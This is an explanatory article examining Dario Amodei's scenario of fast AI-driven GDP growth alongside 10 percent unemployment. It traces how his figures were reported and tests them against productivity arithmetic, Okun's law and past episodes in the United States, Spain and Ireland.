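# Amodei's scenario of 5 percent GDP growth with 10 percent unemployment

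## What Amodei said and what the two numbers measure

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In January 2026 he said that AI could bring very fast economic growth and high unemployment at the same time. The two rarely go together. Unemployment tends to fall when output grows faster than its trend, because firms hire, and to rise when output grows more slowly. Economists call this Okun's law, after Arthur Okun, who described it in 1962. Amodei's scenario departs from it because machines would produce much of the extra output and leave the people they replace without work.

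Amodei has put figures on this idea several times since May 2025, and they differ. The best-known version pairs 5 percent growth with 10 percent unemployment. It spread widely in May 2026 as if it were new, although he had said it four months earlier.

### The Davos interview

Amodei gave the figures on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Emma Tucker, editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, interviewed him, as Axios reported in *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026). The blogger Ernest Chiang published a transcript in *Read With Me*.

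Tucker asked whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei said no, and gave the economy as one example of the risks. He expected the technology to bring "very high GDP growth and potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". He said that people think of high growth as meaning jobs for everyone. The figures he gave were "five or 10% GDP growth" with "10% unemployment", a combination he called "not logically inconsistent at all", though he said it had never happened before.

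Amodei predicted high growth but presented high unemployment only as a possibility. He said AI is "going to take us" to high growth, and later in the interview he predicted fast growth rates for the developed world. He qualified high unemployment with "potentially" and the figures themselves with "could", and he named no year for either. He was also inconsistent about how rare the combination has been, saying first that it had "almost" never occurred and a moment later that it never had. A single past case would refute only the second claim.

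Growth of 5 percent and unemployment of 10 percent are logically consistent. Growth measures output and unemployment measures people looking for work, and a country can produce more with fewer workers if each remaining worker produces enough extra. How likely that is depends on facts about AI and labour markets, and Amodei turned to his own company for those.

Amodei called coding a microcosm of what was coming. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code, and instead edited what Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's latest model, wrote. Anthropic had just released Claude Cowork, a version of its coding tool for other kinds of tasks, which its staff had built in a week and a half, almost entirely with Opus. Amodei said engineers still had something to do, because a person who does only 10 percent of the work still has a job, or can move up a level. He did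 not expect this to last, because the models would do more and more. He said software would become cheap, perhaps essentially free, so that the people at a single meeting might have an app made for a few cents, but whole careers built over decades might disappear.

Anthropic's engineers, Amodei's example, still had their jobs, and several more things would have to happen for national unemployment to reach 10 percent. AI would have to take over other knowledge work (work done mainly by thinking, writing and calculating) as it has coding, and employers outside the software industry would have to adopt it fast. Amodei himself observed that start-ups adopt AI much more quickly than traditional companies do. People who lose their jobs would also have to stay out of work for a while, since someone who finds a new job within weeks adds little to the unemployment rate. But Amodei expected more jobs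 in the physical world and fewer in knowledge work, with robotics advancing more slowly than software. That prediction works against his scenario, because a paralegal who becomes an electrician is unemployed only between the two jobs.

Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Amodei was also discussing the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheap, people may use so much more of it that total demand rises.

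At Davos, Amodei proposed measuring the change first. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for, and he argued that any policy made without such data would be blind. The next step would be to help workers adapt, either within their jobs or by moving to new ones. He also thought government would have to play a role in a displacement this large. He said there would be enough money, and that growth might even balance the budget without further action, but the difficulty would be getting the money to the right people.

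Amodei expressed his fear about distribution most clearly at the end, when an audience member asked what AI companies owe to the countries and people left behind. He described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley and the rest scattered, form their own economy and break away from everyone else. The economy as a whole might grow 10 percent while theirs grew 50 percent. He called this almost dystopian, and asked how the growth could reach Mississippi too.

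An economy could reach Amodei's lower growth figure, and then pass it, while most people in it saw no gain. Suppose the group produces a tenth of national output (an assumption, since Amodei gave no share), grows by 50 percent in a year, and everyone else's output stays flat. National output then rises by 5 percent. By the second year the group accounts for about 14 percent of output, and another year of 50 percent growth raises the national rate to about 7 percent.

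### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

Some accounts of the Davos remark give unemployment of up to 20 percent. That number comes from an earlier interview, which Axios published on 28 May as *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In it, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He made a similar prediction to Anderson Cooper of CNN. The local station KRDO carried an account of that prediction, which gives unemployment of up to 20 percent "in the near future".

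Amodei had also paired high growth with high unemployment before Davos, in the Axios interview. He imagined a world in which cancer is cured, the budget is balanced, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", a line that the Miami Herald repeated in 2026. Both numbers are at least as high as the ones he gave at Davos. He presented this as a picture of AI going well in most respects and gave no date for it.

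Reports began changing the figures almost immediately. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026), a report discussed on Slashdot, turned "five or 10%" growth into a range of 5 to 10 percent and kept unemployment at 10 percent. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*, from PYMNTS, also traced the remark to the Wall Street Journal interview. Two days after Davos, *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026), a brief from the local site AI Coachella Valley, paired growth of 5 to 10 percent with unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. The interview with Tucker contains only the 10 percent unemployment figure, so the brief probably combined it with the Axios range. Amodei may also have repeated the wider range elsewhere in Davos that week, either on a panel with Demis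 Hassabis of Google DeepMind or in an interview with Bloomberg.

Dong-Ilbo's *AI-driven layoffs highlight need for policy overhaul in new economy* (2026), published in South Korea that spring, opens with a US unemployment figure of 10.2 percent that did not come from Amodei. It comes from a fictional account of June 2028 by Citrini Research, a Substack publisher whose name the article spells "Citroni". In that story, AI puts highly paid office workers out of work, they spend less, and a mortgage crisis follows. Unemployment is close to the rate in Amodei's scenario, but the expected surge in growth never arrives. The article describes a combination closer to Amodei's in South Korea, where demand for AI chips could raise national growth while office jobs disappear.

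### How an old remark became news in May 2026

On 16 May 2026 a video of the Davos interview came out again. The next day the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a summary and a transcript under the title *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026), which describes a "new normal" of high growth alongside high unemployment. The article mentions that the conversation took place in January, but it also calls it Amodei's latest interview and introduces it with Anthropic's May figures of 44 billion dollars in annual recurring revenue and a valuation above 900 billion. In the interview itself, Amodei put revenue for 2025 at roughly 10 billion.

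The date is clear from the transcript. It has Tucker's questions in the same order, the same growth and unemployment figures, and the same story about engineers who have stopped writing code. Amodei also again calls Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, the latest model.

Retellings also made the claims sound more certain. Huxiu's summary says Claude does 90 percent of software development on its own, but Amodei had said only that engineers would still have a job even if they did 10 percent of the work. On 18 May a user on X posted a clip whose caption said that AI "will lead to" very high growth and very high unemployment, and that a rate of "10%+" was possible. The caption omitted the word "potentially" from the first claim and left out the growth figures.

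The broadcaster Public TV then embedded that X post in a report on a different interview, the Indian news agency ANI's account of a conversation between Amodei and Fox News. A copy of the report, New Kerala's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Will Replace Entry-Level Jobs, Trigger Employment Crisis* (2026), is dated 19 May. The Fox quotations in the report contain no growth figure or unemployment rate, though the embedded post could easily lead a reader to think Amodei gave Fox both numbers. In the quotations, he warns that "we may indeed have a serious employment crisis", expects big effects in one to five years, and suggests that governments may eventually need to tax AI companies.

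The Fox recording is probably much older than ANI's report, too. ANI gave no recording date, but Fox News has a video online of what appears to be the same interview, and Amodei's wording suggests that it dates from mid-2025, about a year before the report. He tells Fox that AI is probably at the level of "a smart college student" and reaching beyond it. He used the same comparison with CNN in May 2025, and gave Axios the same horizon of one to five years that month. By January 2026, he was saying that Claude had built most of a product, so the college student comparison would have been a modest description of AI by then.

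The shortest form of Amodei's remark is now "5 percent growth with 10 percent unemployment". It omits the words "or ten", so it gives only the milder version of what he said, with growth at half his higher figure of 10 percent.

### His figures side by side

Amodei told Tucker at Davos that he might soon publish something on the dangers of AI. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared later that month. It repeats his warning about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and his suggestion, from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. It does not give an unemployment rate to accompany that growth.

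| Date | Occasion | Growth per year | Unemployment or job loss | Time horizon | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Interview with Axios | None with this forecast | 10 to 20 percent; half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years | Possibility ("could") |
| May 2025 | Same interview, as the Miami Herald quotes it | 10 percent | 20 percent of people without jobs | None | Imagined scenario |
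| May 2025 | CNN interview, in KRDO's copy | None | Up to 20 percent | "Near future" | Possibility |
| Probably 2025 | Interview with Fox News | None | "Serious employment crisis", no rate | One to five years | Possibility ("may") |
| 20 January 2026 | Davos, in Chiang's transcript | 5 or 10 percent | 10 percent | None | Fast growth forecast, high unemployment possible |
| 20 January 2026 | Same interview | 50 percent within a group of 10 million | Everyone else left behind | None | Outcome he fears |
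| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | 10 to 20 percent | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years for the jobs | Possibilities |

Amodei's unemployment figure went from a range of 10 to 20 percent in earlier statements to 10 percent alone in later ones. This is weak evidence that he revised his forecast, because he was speaking off the cuff at Davos, and his essay, which followed within days, has growth going up to 20 percent. The time horizon matters more for anyone who wants to check his predictions. He gives one only for his warnings about jobs, and he doesn't say in any version when 5 percent growth and 10 percent unemployment should occur together.

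The period he gave Axios runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the earliest date has already passed. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay on X that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, saw a sharp tension between that essay and Amodei's repeated warnings. McCrory was talking about the record so far and Amodei about the next few years, but McCrory's finding counts against the fastest version of the forecast.

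### What growth and unemployment measure

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a given period. Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage increase in GDP after removing inflation. If spending on output rises by 7 percent and prices rise by 2 percent, real growth is about 5 percent. Amodei presumably means real growth, since inflation alone could raise GDP by 10 percent in money terms with no extra output.

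The nearly free software in his example is hard to capture in GDP, which mostly records what people buy. If someone pays a few cents to have an app made instead of buying one for 50 dollars, recorded spending falls, even though the person is no worse off. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, and when they succeed, real output still rises. But they do this less well for new or custom-made products. Some of what AI produces may never show up in the growth rate, so 5 percent may be harder to reach than the engineers' experience suggests.

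The unemployment rate is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by the number who are either working or looking. In the United States, a person normally must have actively searched for work in the past four weeks to count as unemployed. The rate leaves out retired people, full-time students who are not seeking work, people caring for family, and people who want a job but have stopped looking. Someone who wants full-time work but has found only ten hours a week counts as employed.

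Because of these exclusions, the unemployment rate can fall even when nobody finds work. If 10 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and 5 of them stop looking, the rate drops from 10 percent to 5.3 percent (5 out of 95). The rate is especially likely to understate the loss of entry-level jobs, which are Amodei's main worry. A firm that uses AI for its junior work may hire fewer graduates without dismissing anyone. Those graduates count as unemployed only if they keep applying, so one who goes back to university for another degree instead is not counted.

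When Amodei spoke of 20 percent of people not having jobs, he almost certainly meant 20 percent of those who want to work. About four in ten Americans aged 16 or over already have no job, most of them because they are retired, studying or looking after others. If that share were only 20 percent, employment would be far higher than it is now.

For comparison, US unemployment was 4.3 percent in January 2026, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Josh Bivens calculated in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, that the economy grew 2.2 percent over 2025, close to the 2.4 percent average of the preceding five years. Growth slowed in the last quarter to an annualised 1.4 percent, which is how much output would grow in a full year at that quarter's pace. Bivens attributed part of the slowdown to federal spending cuts and a government shutdown.

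From that starting point, both numbers would have to multiply by about 2.3. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment means about 17 million looking for work, nearly 10 million more than in January 2026. In a 30 trillion dollar economy, 5 percent growth adds 1.5 trillion in a year, compared with about 660 billion at the 2025 rate. The gap widens if growth lasts. An economy doubles in about 32 years at 2.2 percent, in 14 years at 5 percent and in a little over 7 years at 10 percent. The unemployment rate does not compound in this way. A country can stay at 10 percent for years or pass through it in a few months, and Amodei's pair of figures does not include a duration.

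### Tasks, productivity and the workers' share

Labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked, links the two numbers. It has to rise quickly if output is to grow while fewer people work. Economists who study AI usually trace such gains to tasks, the separate pieces of work that make up a job. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which explains the thinking behind the company's economic model, gives the example of nurses. They perform each of their tasks millions of times a day across the country, and AI comes to support a growing percentage of those instances. Together, all the tasks that people and their machines perform in the United States produce the country's 30 trillion dollars of yearly output.

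AI can automate a task by doing it in place of a person, or augment a person by helping them do it. The two can overlap, as they do for engineers at Anthropic. An engineer who edits code that Claude has written has an augmented job, but most of the job's former tasks are automated. Automation and augmentation both raise output per hour, so we can't tell from a productivity figure alone whether workers are more valuable to their employer or closer to losing their jobs. Augmentation may also eliminate other people's jobs if three people with AI can do the work of five and the firm has no use for more output.

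Who gains from the extra output depends on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income. If the economy grows by 5 percent and their total pay does not rise, their share falls to about 57 percent in one year, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. This could happen with unemployment at 4 percent or 10 percent, so the inequality Amodei warned of could arise without mass unemployment.

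## The productivity growth the combination requires

A simple identity gives the productivity growth that Amodei's scenario requires. An economy's output equals the number of people working multiplied by the average output of each, so for small changes the growth rates add up:

growth in output ≈ growth in output per worker + growth in the number of workers

If output per worker rises by 5 percent and employment falls by 1 percent, output grows by about 4 percent. For large changes the sum is too rough, and the exact version multiplies:

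1 + output growth = (1 + growth in output per worker) × (1 + growth in employment)

The same identity works with hours in place of workers. Shawn Sprague, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported in 2014 that American businesses used about 194 billion hours of labour in both 1998 and 2013, although the population had grown by more than 40 million. They produced 42 percent more in 2013, and all of the increase came from higher output per hour. Output has therefore grown without extra work before, but by only 2.4 percent a year, and hours stayed level instead of falling.

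### Worked figures for both of Amodei's pairs

If the labour force stays the same size, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 percent cuts employment by 6.25 percent, from 96 to 90 of every 100 people in the labour force. If this happens in a single year while output grows by 5 percent, output per worker has to rise by 12 percent (1.05 divided by 0.9375). A slower change spreads the job losses over more years and lowers the yearly requirement. The Axios version, with 10 percent growth and 20 percent unemployment, cuts employment by a sixth, from 96 people to 80.

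| Time for unemployment to rise from 4 percent | Yearly rise in output per worker: 5 percent growth, 10 percent unemployment | Yearly rise in output per worker: 10 percent growth, 20 percent unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 6.4 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Two years | 8.4 percent | 20.5 percent |
| One year | 12.0 percent | 32.0 percent |

A constant labour force is a fair assumption for the United States now. According to Federal Reserve (2026) data, the potential labour force (the size of the labour force when the economy is running normally) grows by 0.04 percent in 2026, down from more than 1 percent a year in 2023 and 2024. If growth of 1 percent a year returned, extra workers would supply part of the extra output, and the productivity growth required over five years for the milder pair would drop from 6.4 to 5.3 percent a year.

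In May 2025 CNN asked Aaron Sojourner, a labour economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, about the harsher pair. He said that Amodei was imagining "a 30% jump in labor productivity" and called the vision wildly unprecedented. He gave no period for the jump, but his figure is close to the 32 percent in the table for a change within one year. It is too high as a yearly rate for a change spread over five years, which would require output per worker to rise by about 14 percent a year, or 93 percent in total.

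### The American record

For comparison, Sojourner said that labour productivity grew by just 2 to 3 percent while computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s. That range slightly overstates growth in the 1980s. The decade averages below come from the quarterly index in Sprague's article for BLS, and the last two rows come from official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

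| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3.3 percent | All businesses |
| 1960s | 3.1 percent | All businesses |
| 1970s | 2.0 percent | All businesses |
| 1980s | 1.7 percent | All businesses |
| 1990s | 2.3 percent | All businesses |
| 2000s | 2.7 percent | All businesses |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 percent | Businesses outside farming |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 percent | Businesses outside farming |

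Productivity growth has not come near 6.4 percent in any decade. Shorter periods are a fairer test, since Amodei's scenario might last only a few years, but they also fall short. The best five years in the index, from early 1961 to early 1966, averaged 4.6 percent. The best two years, from early 1949 to early 1951, averaged 5.7 percent, below the 8.4 percent that a two-year change requires. The best single year, from spring 1949 to spring 1950, reached 9 percent as the country came out of a recession.

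The year 2009 comes closest to the job losses in the one-year version of Amodei's scenario. Between the last quarter of 2008 and the last quarter of 2009, hours worked in American businesses fell by 6 percent, almost exactly the scenario's cut in employment. Productivity rose by 5.6 percent, the fastest four-quarter rise in more than 35 years, and unemployment approached 10 percent, but output fell by 0.6 percent. In the one-year version, output would have to rise by 5 percent despite a similar loss of labour.

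The latest official figures are much lower than any of these requirements. Productivity outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but only 2.1 percent over the full year, the same as the average since 1947, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

These statistics measure output per hour in business, while the worked figures concern output per worker in the whole economy. Businesses outside farming produce about 76 percent of GDP, so if output in the rest of the economy (government, non-profit organisations, households and farms) stayed flat, their output would have to grow by 6.6 percent for GDP to grow by 5 percent.

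### What Okun's law implies

The identity holds whatever happens, because it is only arithmetic. Okun's law is an observed pattern, and a common version for the United States is:

change in the unemployment rate = −0.5 × (output growth − trend growth)

Trend growth is the rate at which the economy's capacity to produce expands. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) puts it at 2.1 percent a year until 2030. That forecast already includes some faster productivity growth as businesses adopt generative AI. With a trend of 2 percent, a year of 5 percent growth should lower unemployment by 1.5 percentage points, for example from 4 percent to 2.5 percent.

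In Amodei's scenario, output grows 5 percent a year while unemployment rises to 10 percent. If unemployment climbs from 4 percent over five years, it rises 1.2 points a year. Under Okun's law, each one-point rise in unemployment goes with output growth about two points below trend, so growth would have to be 2.4 points below trend each year. Trend growth would then have to be about 7.4 percent, three and a half times the CBO's estimate.

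The identity gave 6.4 percent for the same five years. The two numbers differ because firms do not cut staff in proportion to a shortfall in output. Hiring and training cost money, so firms first shorten hours or let people work less intensively. Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016), in *Okun's Law*, used American data from 1948 to 2013 to measure how output affects employment and how employment affects unemployment. When output fell 1 percent below its long-run level, employment fell by about 0.67 percent. When employment fell by 1 percent, the unemployment rate rose by only about 0.73 points, since some people stopped looking for work. Together, these figures imply that a 1 percent shortfall in output raises the unemployment rate by roughly 0.5 points.

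A yearly shortfall of 2.4 percent would therefore cut employment by about 1.6 percent, and shorter hours and less intensive work would account for the other 0.8 points. Output per worker would rise by about 6.6 percent a year, while the economy's capacity would rise by 7.4 percent. The gap between 6.6 and 6.4 comes mostly from people leaving the labour force, whose size the worked example held constant.

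AI would probably not produce the same slack. Firms keep idle staff through a recession because they expect to need them again, but they may not expect that once software has taken over the work. If employers dismissed the people they no longer needed, the required trend would be closer to 6.4 percent.

The trend growth required also depends heavily on the country. Ball and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −0.16 for Japan, where large firms have a tradition of lifetime employment, and −0.82 for Spain, where many workers are on temporary contracts. To produce Amodei's combination, trend growth would have to reach 12.5 percent with the Japanese coefficient, but only 6.5 percent with the Spanish one.

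Okun's law has held up well. Ball and colleagues found that, with a fixed coefficient, output accounted for up to 87 percent of the movement in American unemployment around its long-run level. Letting the coefficient change in 2003 raised that only to 89 percent. They also found little sign that the law broke down during the "jobless recoveries" after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09, although many economists had thought it did. Hiring was weak in those recoveries mainly because output was growing slowly. A weak year for jobs would therefore not be enough to show that AI has ended the old relationship.

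Still, Okun's law describes an economy in which changes in spending cause most of the short-run movement in output, and firms hire to meet demand. Ball and colleagues treat unusual changes in productivity as part of the unemployment that the equation leaves unexplained. AI could make that unexplained part large. If a company can meet new orders by running more software, its hiring will respond less to growth, and a coefficient estimated from past data will be wrong.

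AI could also raise the long-run unemployment rate, which economists call the natural rate. If displaced office workers could not do the available jobs and the natural rate rose to 10 percent, the economy could operate at full capacity with 10 percent of the labour force out of work. The simple formula would be misleading in this case because it assumes a constant natural rate. Trend growth of 5 percent would be enough, with output per worker rising by the 6.4 percent from the identity. Extra spending would do much less to reduce this unemployment than unemployment caused by weak demand, because employers would not want the displaced workers' skills.

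### Three readings of the pair

Amodei's remark can mean that unemployment is high during fast growth, that it rises during fast growth, or that one technology causes both the growth and the unemployment. The productivity growth required depends on which he meant.

High unemployment during fast growth is the easiest version of the combination to achieve, and it doesn't require AI. An economy coming out of a deep recession might grow by 5 percent in a year while unemployment falls from 11.5 to 10 percent. Output per worker would have to rise by only about 3.2 percent, because employers would also be hiring. The economy would then match both of Amodei's numbers without departing from Okun's law.

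It is much harder for unemployment to rise during fast growth, and the figures of 6.4 to 12 percent apply only while it is rising. Once unemployment settled at 10 percent, employment would stop falling, and 5 percent growth would require output per worker to rise 5 percent a year. That is still faster than in the best five years in the American index.

In the transcript that Chiang published, Amodei attributes the combination to AI, calling high growth with potentially high unemployment "the signature of this technology". The two national statistics can't establish that cause on their own. Spending on data centres might raise growth to 5 percent in the same year that a collapse in house building raised unemployment to 10 percent, and AI would have caused only the growth. To test his claim, economists would have to estimate what growth and unemployment would have been without AI. Amodei could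 also be right about the mechanism but wrong about the size, for example if AI pushed growth to 4 percent and unemployment to 7 percent.

### How job loss can stay out of the unemployment rate

A large loss of work could also occur without unemployment reaching 10 percent. Of the same 100 people, 96 work 40 hours a week. If AI removes 6.25 percent of those hours, the unemployment rate depends on who loses them and what those people do next.

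| What happens | People working | People looking for work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people lose their jobs and all keep looking | 90 | 10 | 10.0 percent |
| Six lose their jobs and three stop looking | 90 | 7 | 7.2 percent |
| Six lose their jobs and all stop looking | 90 | 4 | 4.3 percent |
| Nobody loses a job, and the working week falls to 37.5 hours | 96 | 4 | 4.0 percent |

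Total hours are the same in every row, so a given rise in output requires the same rise in output per hour in each. Only the first row matches Amodei's figure. If half of the people who lost their jobs stopped looking for work, unemployment would reach 10 percent only after about 11 of the 96 had lost their jobs. With 5 percent growth over five years, output per worker would then have to rise by 7.6 percent a year instead of 6.4 percent.

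Something like this happened after the 2008–09 recession. From the end of 2011 to the end of 2014, American output fell further behind its earlier trend, which should have pushed unemployment up slightly. Instead, unemployment fell by almost three points relative to its long-run level. Ball and colleagues traced the fall to people leaving the labour force. The participation rate, the share of people aged 16 or over who are working or looking for work, had dropped from 66 percent in late 2008 to 63 percent in late 2014, and employment had not returned to its old path. The participation rate is an imperfect guide to AI's effects, though, because an ageing population also lowers it. CBO expects demographic change to lower the rate from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036.

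Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that cutting everyone's hours would be a far more pleasant way to reduce work than unemployment. A three-day week for everyone involves the same total hours as a 40 percent unemployment rate, he said, but the shorter week sounds wonderful and the unemployment sounds like a catastrophe. He calculated that American working hours have fallen by roughly 40 percent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, with no matching rise in unemployment.

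That decline took a century and a half, at an average of about a third of a percent a year. To absorb the job losses in Amodei's scenario over five years, hours would have to fall by 1.3 percent a year, roughly four times as fast. Employers would also have to let staff work less instead of using the time AI saves to produce more. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that he could now get 20 hours of work done instead. If the company can sell the extra output, its staff keep their jobs but work as long as before.

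## Past cases of fast growth with high unemployment

At Davos, Amodei first said that fast growth and high unemployment had almost never occurred together, then that they never had. But from 1987 to 1997, Ireland's output grew by an average of 6 percent a year while unemployment averaged 14 percent. The United States and Spain have also had years close to the figures in his scenario. In almost all of these cases, unemployment was high before the growth began and fell as the economy grew, whereas Amodei expects AI to push unemployment up.

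### The record in three countries

The growth rates below are calculated from annual output in three series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service: *Real Gross Domestic Product* for the United States, *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Spain* and *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Ireland*. American unemployment rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*, except the 1934 rate, which comes from *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (Darby, 1975). That paper also gives lower rates for the 1930s that count people on federal relief work as employed. The Spanish and Irish unemployment rates are OECD figures from FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* for each country.

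| Episode | Growth in each year (percent) | Unemployment in each year (percent) | Direction of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 1934–37, standard count | 10.8, 8.9, 12.9, 5.1 | 21.7, 20.1, 16.9, 14.3 | Falling |
| United States 1934–37, Darby's count | 10.8, 8.9, 12.9, 5.1 | 17.0, 15.2, 10.1, 9.2 | Falling |
| United States 1983–84 | 4.6, 7.2 | 9.6, 7.5 | Almost level, then falling |
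| Spain 1987–90 | 5.5, 5.1, 4.8, 3.8 | 19.7, 18.7, 16.5, 15.5 | Falling |
| Spain 1998–2000 | 4.4, 4.5, 5.2 | 16.4, 13.6, 11.9 | Falling |
| Ireland 1984–85 | 4.4, 3.1 | 15.5, 16.8 | Rising |
| Ireland 1987–90 | 4.7, 5.2, 5.8, 8.5 | 16.6, 16.2, 14.7, 13.5 | Falling |
| Ireland 1991–93 | 1.9, 3.3, 2.7 | 14.8, 15.4, 15.6 | Rising |
| Ireland 1994–97 | 5.8, 9.6, 7.4, 11.0 | 14.3, 12.3, 11.7, 9.9 | Falling |

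On the standard count, growth was at least 5 percent and unemployment at least 10 percent in 16 separate years up to 2019: six in the United States (1934 to 1937, 1939 and 1940), three in Spain and seven in Ireland, the last of them in 2014. Unemployment was falling in all 16, and also in 2021 and 2022, when Spain met both limits again as it recovered from the pandemic. Two other years narrowly missed the limits. The United States had 4.6 percent growth with 9.6 percent unemployment in 1983, and Ireland had 11 percent growth with 9.9 percent unemployment in 1997.

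In 2006, Poland's economy grew by about 6 percent with unemployment near 14 percent, and South Africa's grew by more than 5 percent with unemployment above 20 percent. Many Poles had lost jobs in state industries after central planning ended, and a slowdown in the early 2000s had put more people out of work. In South Africa, apartheid had kept most of the Black majority out of skilled work and far from the cities where firms were hiring, and years of growth had not undone that.

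Amodei's "never" is therefore wrong. "Almost never" is also too strong if he meant only high unemployment during fast growth, but it is much easier to defend if he meant unemployment that rises during that growth.

### Why unemployment was already high

The American cases are recoveries. Between 1929 and 1933, output fell by 26 percent and unemployment rose from 3 to 25 percent, so the growth that followed mostly put idle workers and factories back to work. The 1983 recovery, which required no unusual technology, followed a recession that the Federal Reserve had caused by raising interest rates to stop inflation. Employment rose by 1.3 percent in 1983 and output per worker by 3.2 percent, and in 1984 another 4.2 million people found work.

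Spain's unemployment rate rose from 2.3 percent in 1974 to 21.9 percent in 1985 as oil prices climbed and old industries shed workers. Over the next three years employment grew by 2.8 percent a year, or 926,000 jobs in total, but the labour force also grew by 1.7 percent a year, which offset much of the gain. Nearly 58 percent of the unemployed in 1985 had been out of work for more than a year, and being out of work that long makes it harder to find a job.

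Spain's strict rules on dismissal make employers wary of hiring, and economists often blame these rules for the country's high unemployment. They can't be the whole explanation, since they should also make employers slower to fire, yet Spanish employment swings more than employment in other large European economies. Temporary contracts, which spread in the 1980s, probably account for part of the difference because firms can let them lapse in a downturn.

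Ireland entered its boom with 16.8 percent unemployment, after years of heavy public debt and weak spending at home. Foreign companies then built factories there and exported from them. The country also had a young population and, unusually, workers who could move to Britain. When British jobs became scarce in the early 1990s, fewer people left and some came back, which helps explain why Irish unemployment rose again between 1990 and 1993 although output kept growing. By 2000 unemployment was 4.4 percent.

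### Counting people on relief work

The American figures for 1936 look like a case of machines replacing people mostly because of a decision about whom to count as employed. Output was slightly above its 1929 level, but by the standard count 3.2 million fewer people were working, and output per worker had risen by nearly 8 percent.

During the Depression the federal government hired millions of unemployed people directly. According to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, one programme, the Civil Works Administration, had about 4 million people at work by January 1934. They built roads, schools and airports, sewed clothes for the poor, or raked leaves and shovelled snow in parks. The standard unemployment figures include people in these programmes as unemployed, because statisticians at the time wanted to measure the shortage of ordinary jobs.

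Darby, then an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this a major error. The relief jobs ran for 24 to 40 hours a week and paid competitive hourly wages, although a relief worker typically earned about half as much in a year as the average full-time employee. Counting these workers as employed lowers the 1936 unemployment rate from 16.9 to 10.1 percent and raises employment that year to 48.1 million, slightly more than in 1929. Unemployment was still higher than in 1929 because the labour force had grown by more than 4 million.

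Darby went further and argued that relief work had crowded out other jobs and that unemployment would have been about 5 percent by 1938 if the Federal Reserve had not tightened its rules for banks. *Three-and-a-Half Million Workers Never Were Lost* (1978), a reply in the journal Economic Inquiry, rejects the idea that relief jobs fully displaced ordinary ones. It argues that more people wanted work than could find it and that firms could not sell enough to hire them.

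The reply makes a good case that the economy was still short of jobs, but Darby's count is closer to the modern definition, which treats anyone who does paid work as employed. Unemployment fell sharply on either count. The dispute matters for recognising Amodei's scenario, because a government that hired displaced office workers on a similar scale could keep the official rate well below 10 percent.

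### Years when growth was fast and unemployment rose

A closer match for what Amodei expects would be a year in which unemployment rose during fast growth. The United States had no such year between 1949 and 1998. Output grew by at least 5 percent in 13 of those years, and unemployment fell in all 13, as Okun's law would predict. The fastest growth in a year of rising unemployment was 4.4 percent in 1963, when the unemployment rate rose from 5.5 to 5.7 percent.

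Ireland in 1984 comes closest to Amodei's scenario. Output grew by 4.4 percent while unemployment rose from 13.9 to 15.5 percent. Foreign-owned factories were exporting more, but higher taxes held back spending at home and more young people were looking for work. Part of the economy was growing without creating enough jobs for everyone else, which resembles the split Amodei fears, although these factories had not put the unemployed out of work.

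Ireland also had fast growth and rising unemployment during the pandemic. According to FRED, Irish output rose by 7.2 percent in 2020 and 16.3 percent in 2021, while unemployment went from 5.0 to 6.3 percent. Multinational drug and technology companies increased their exports as closures put people in shops and restaurants out of work. But unemployment stayed far below 10 percent, and the virus caused the job losses.

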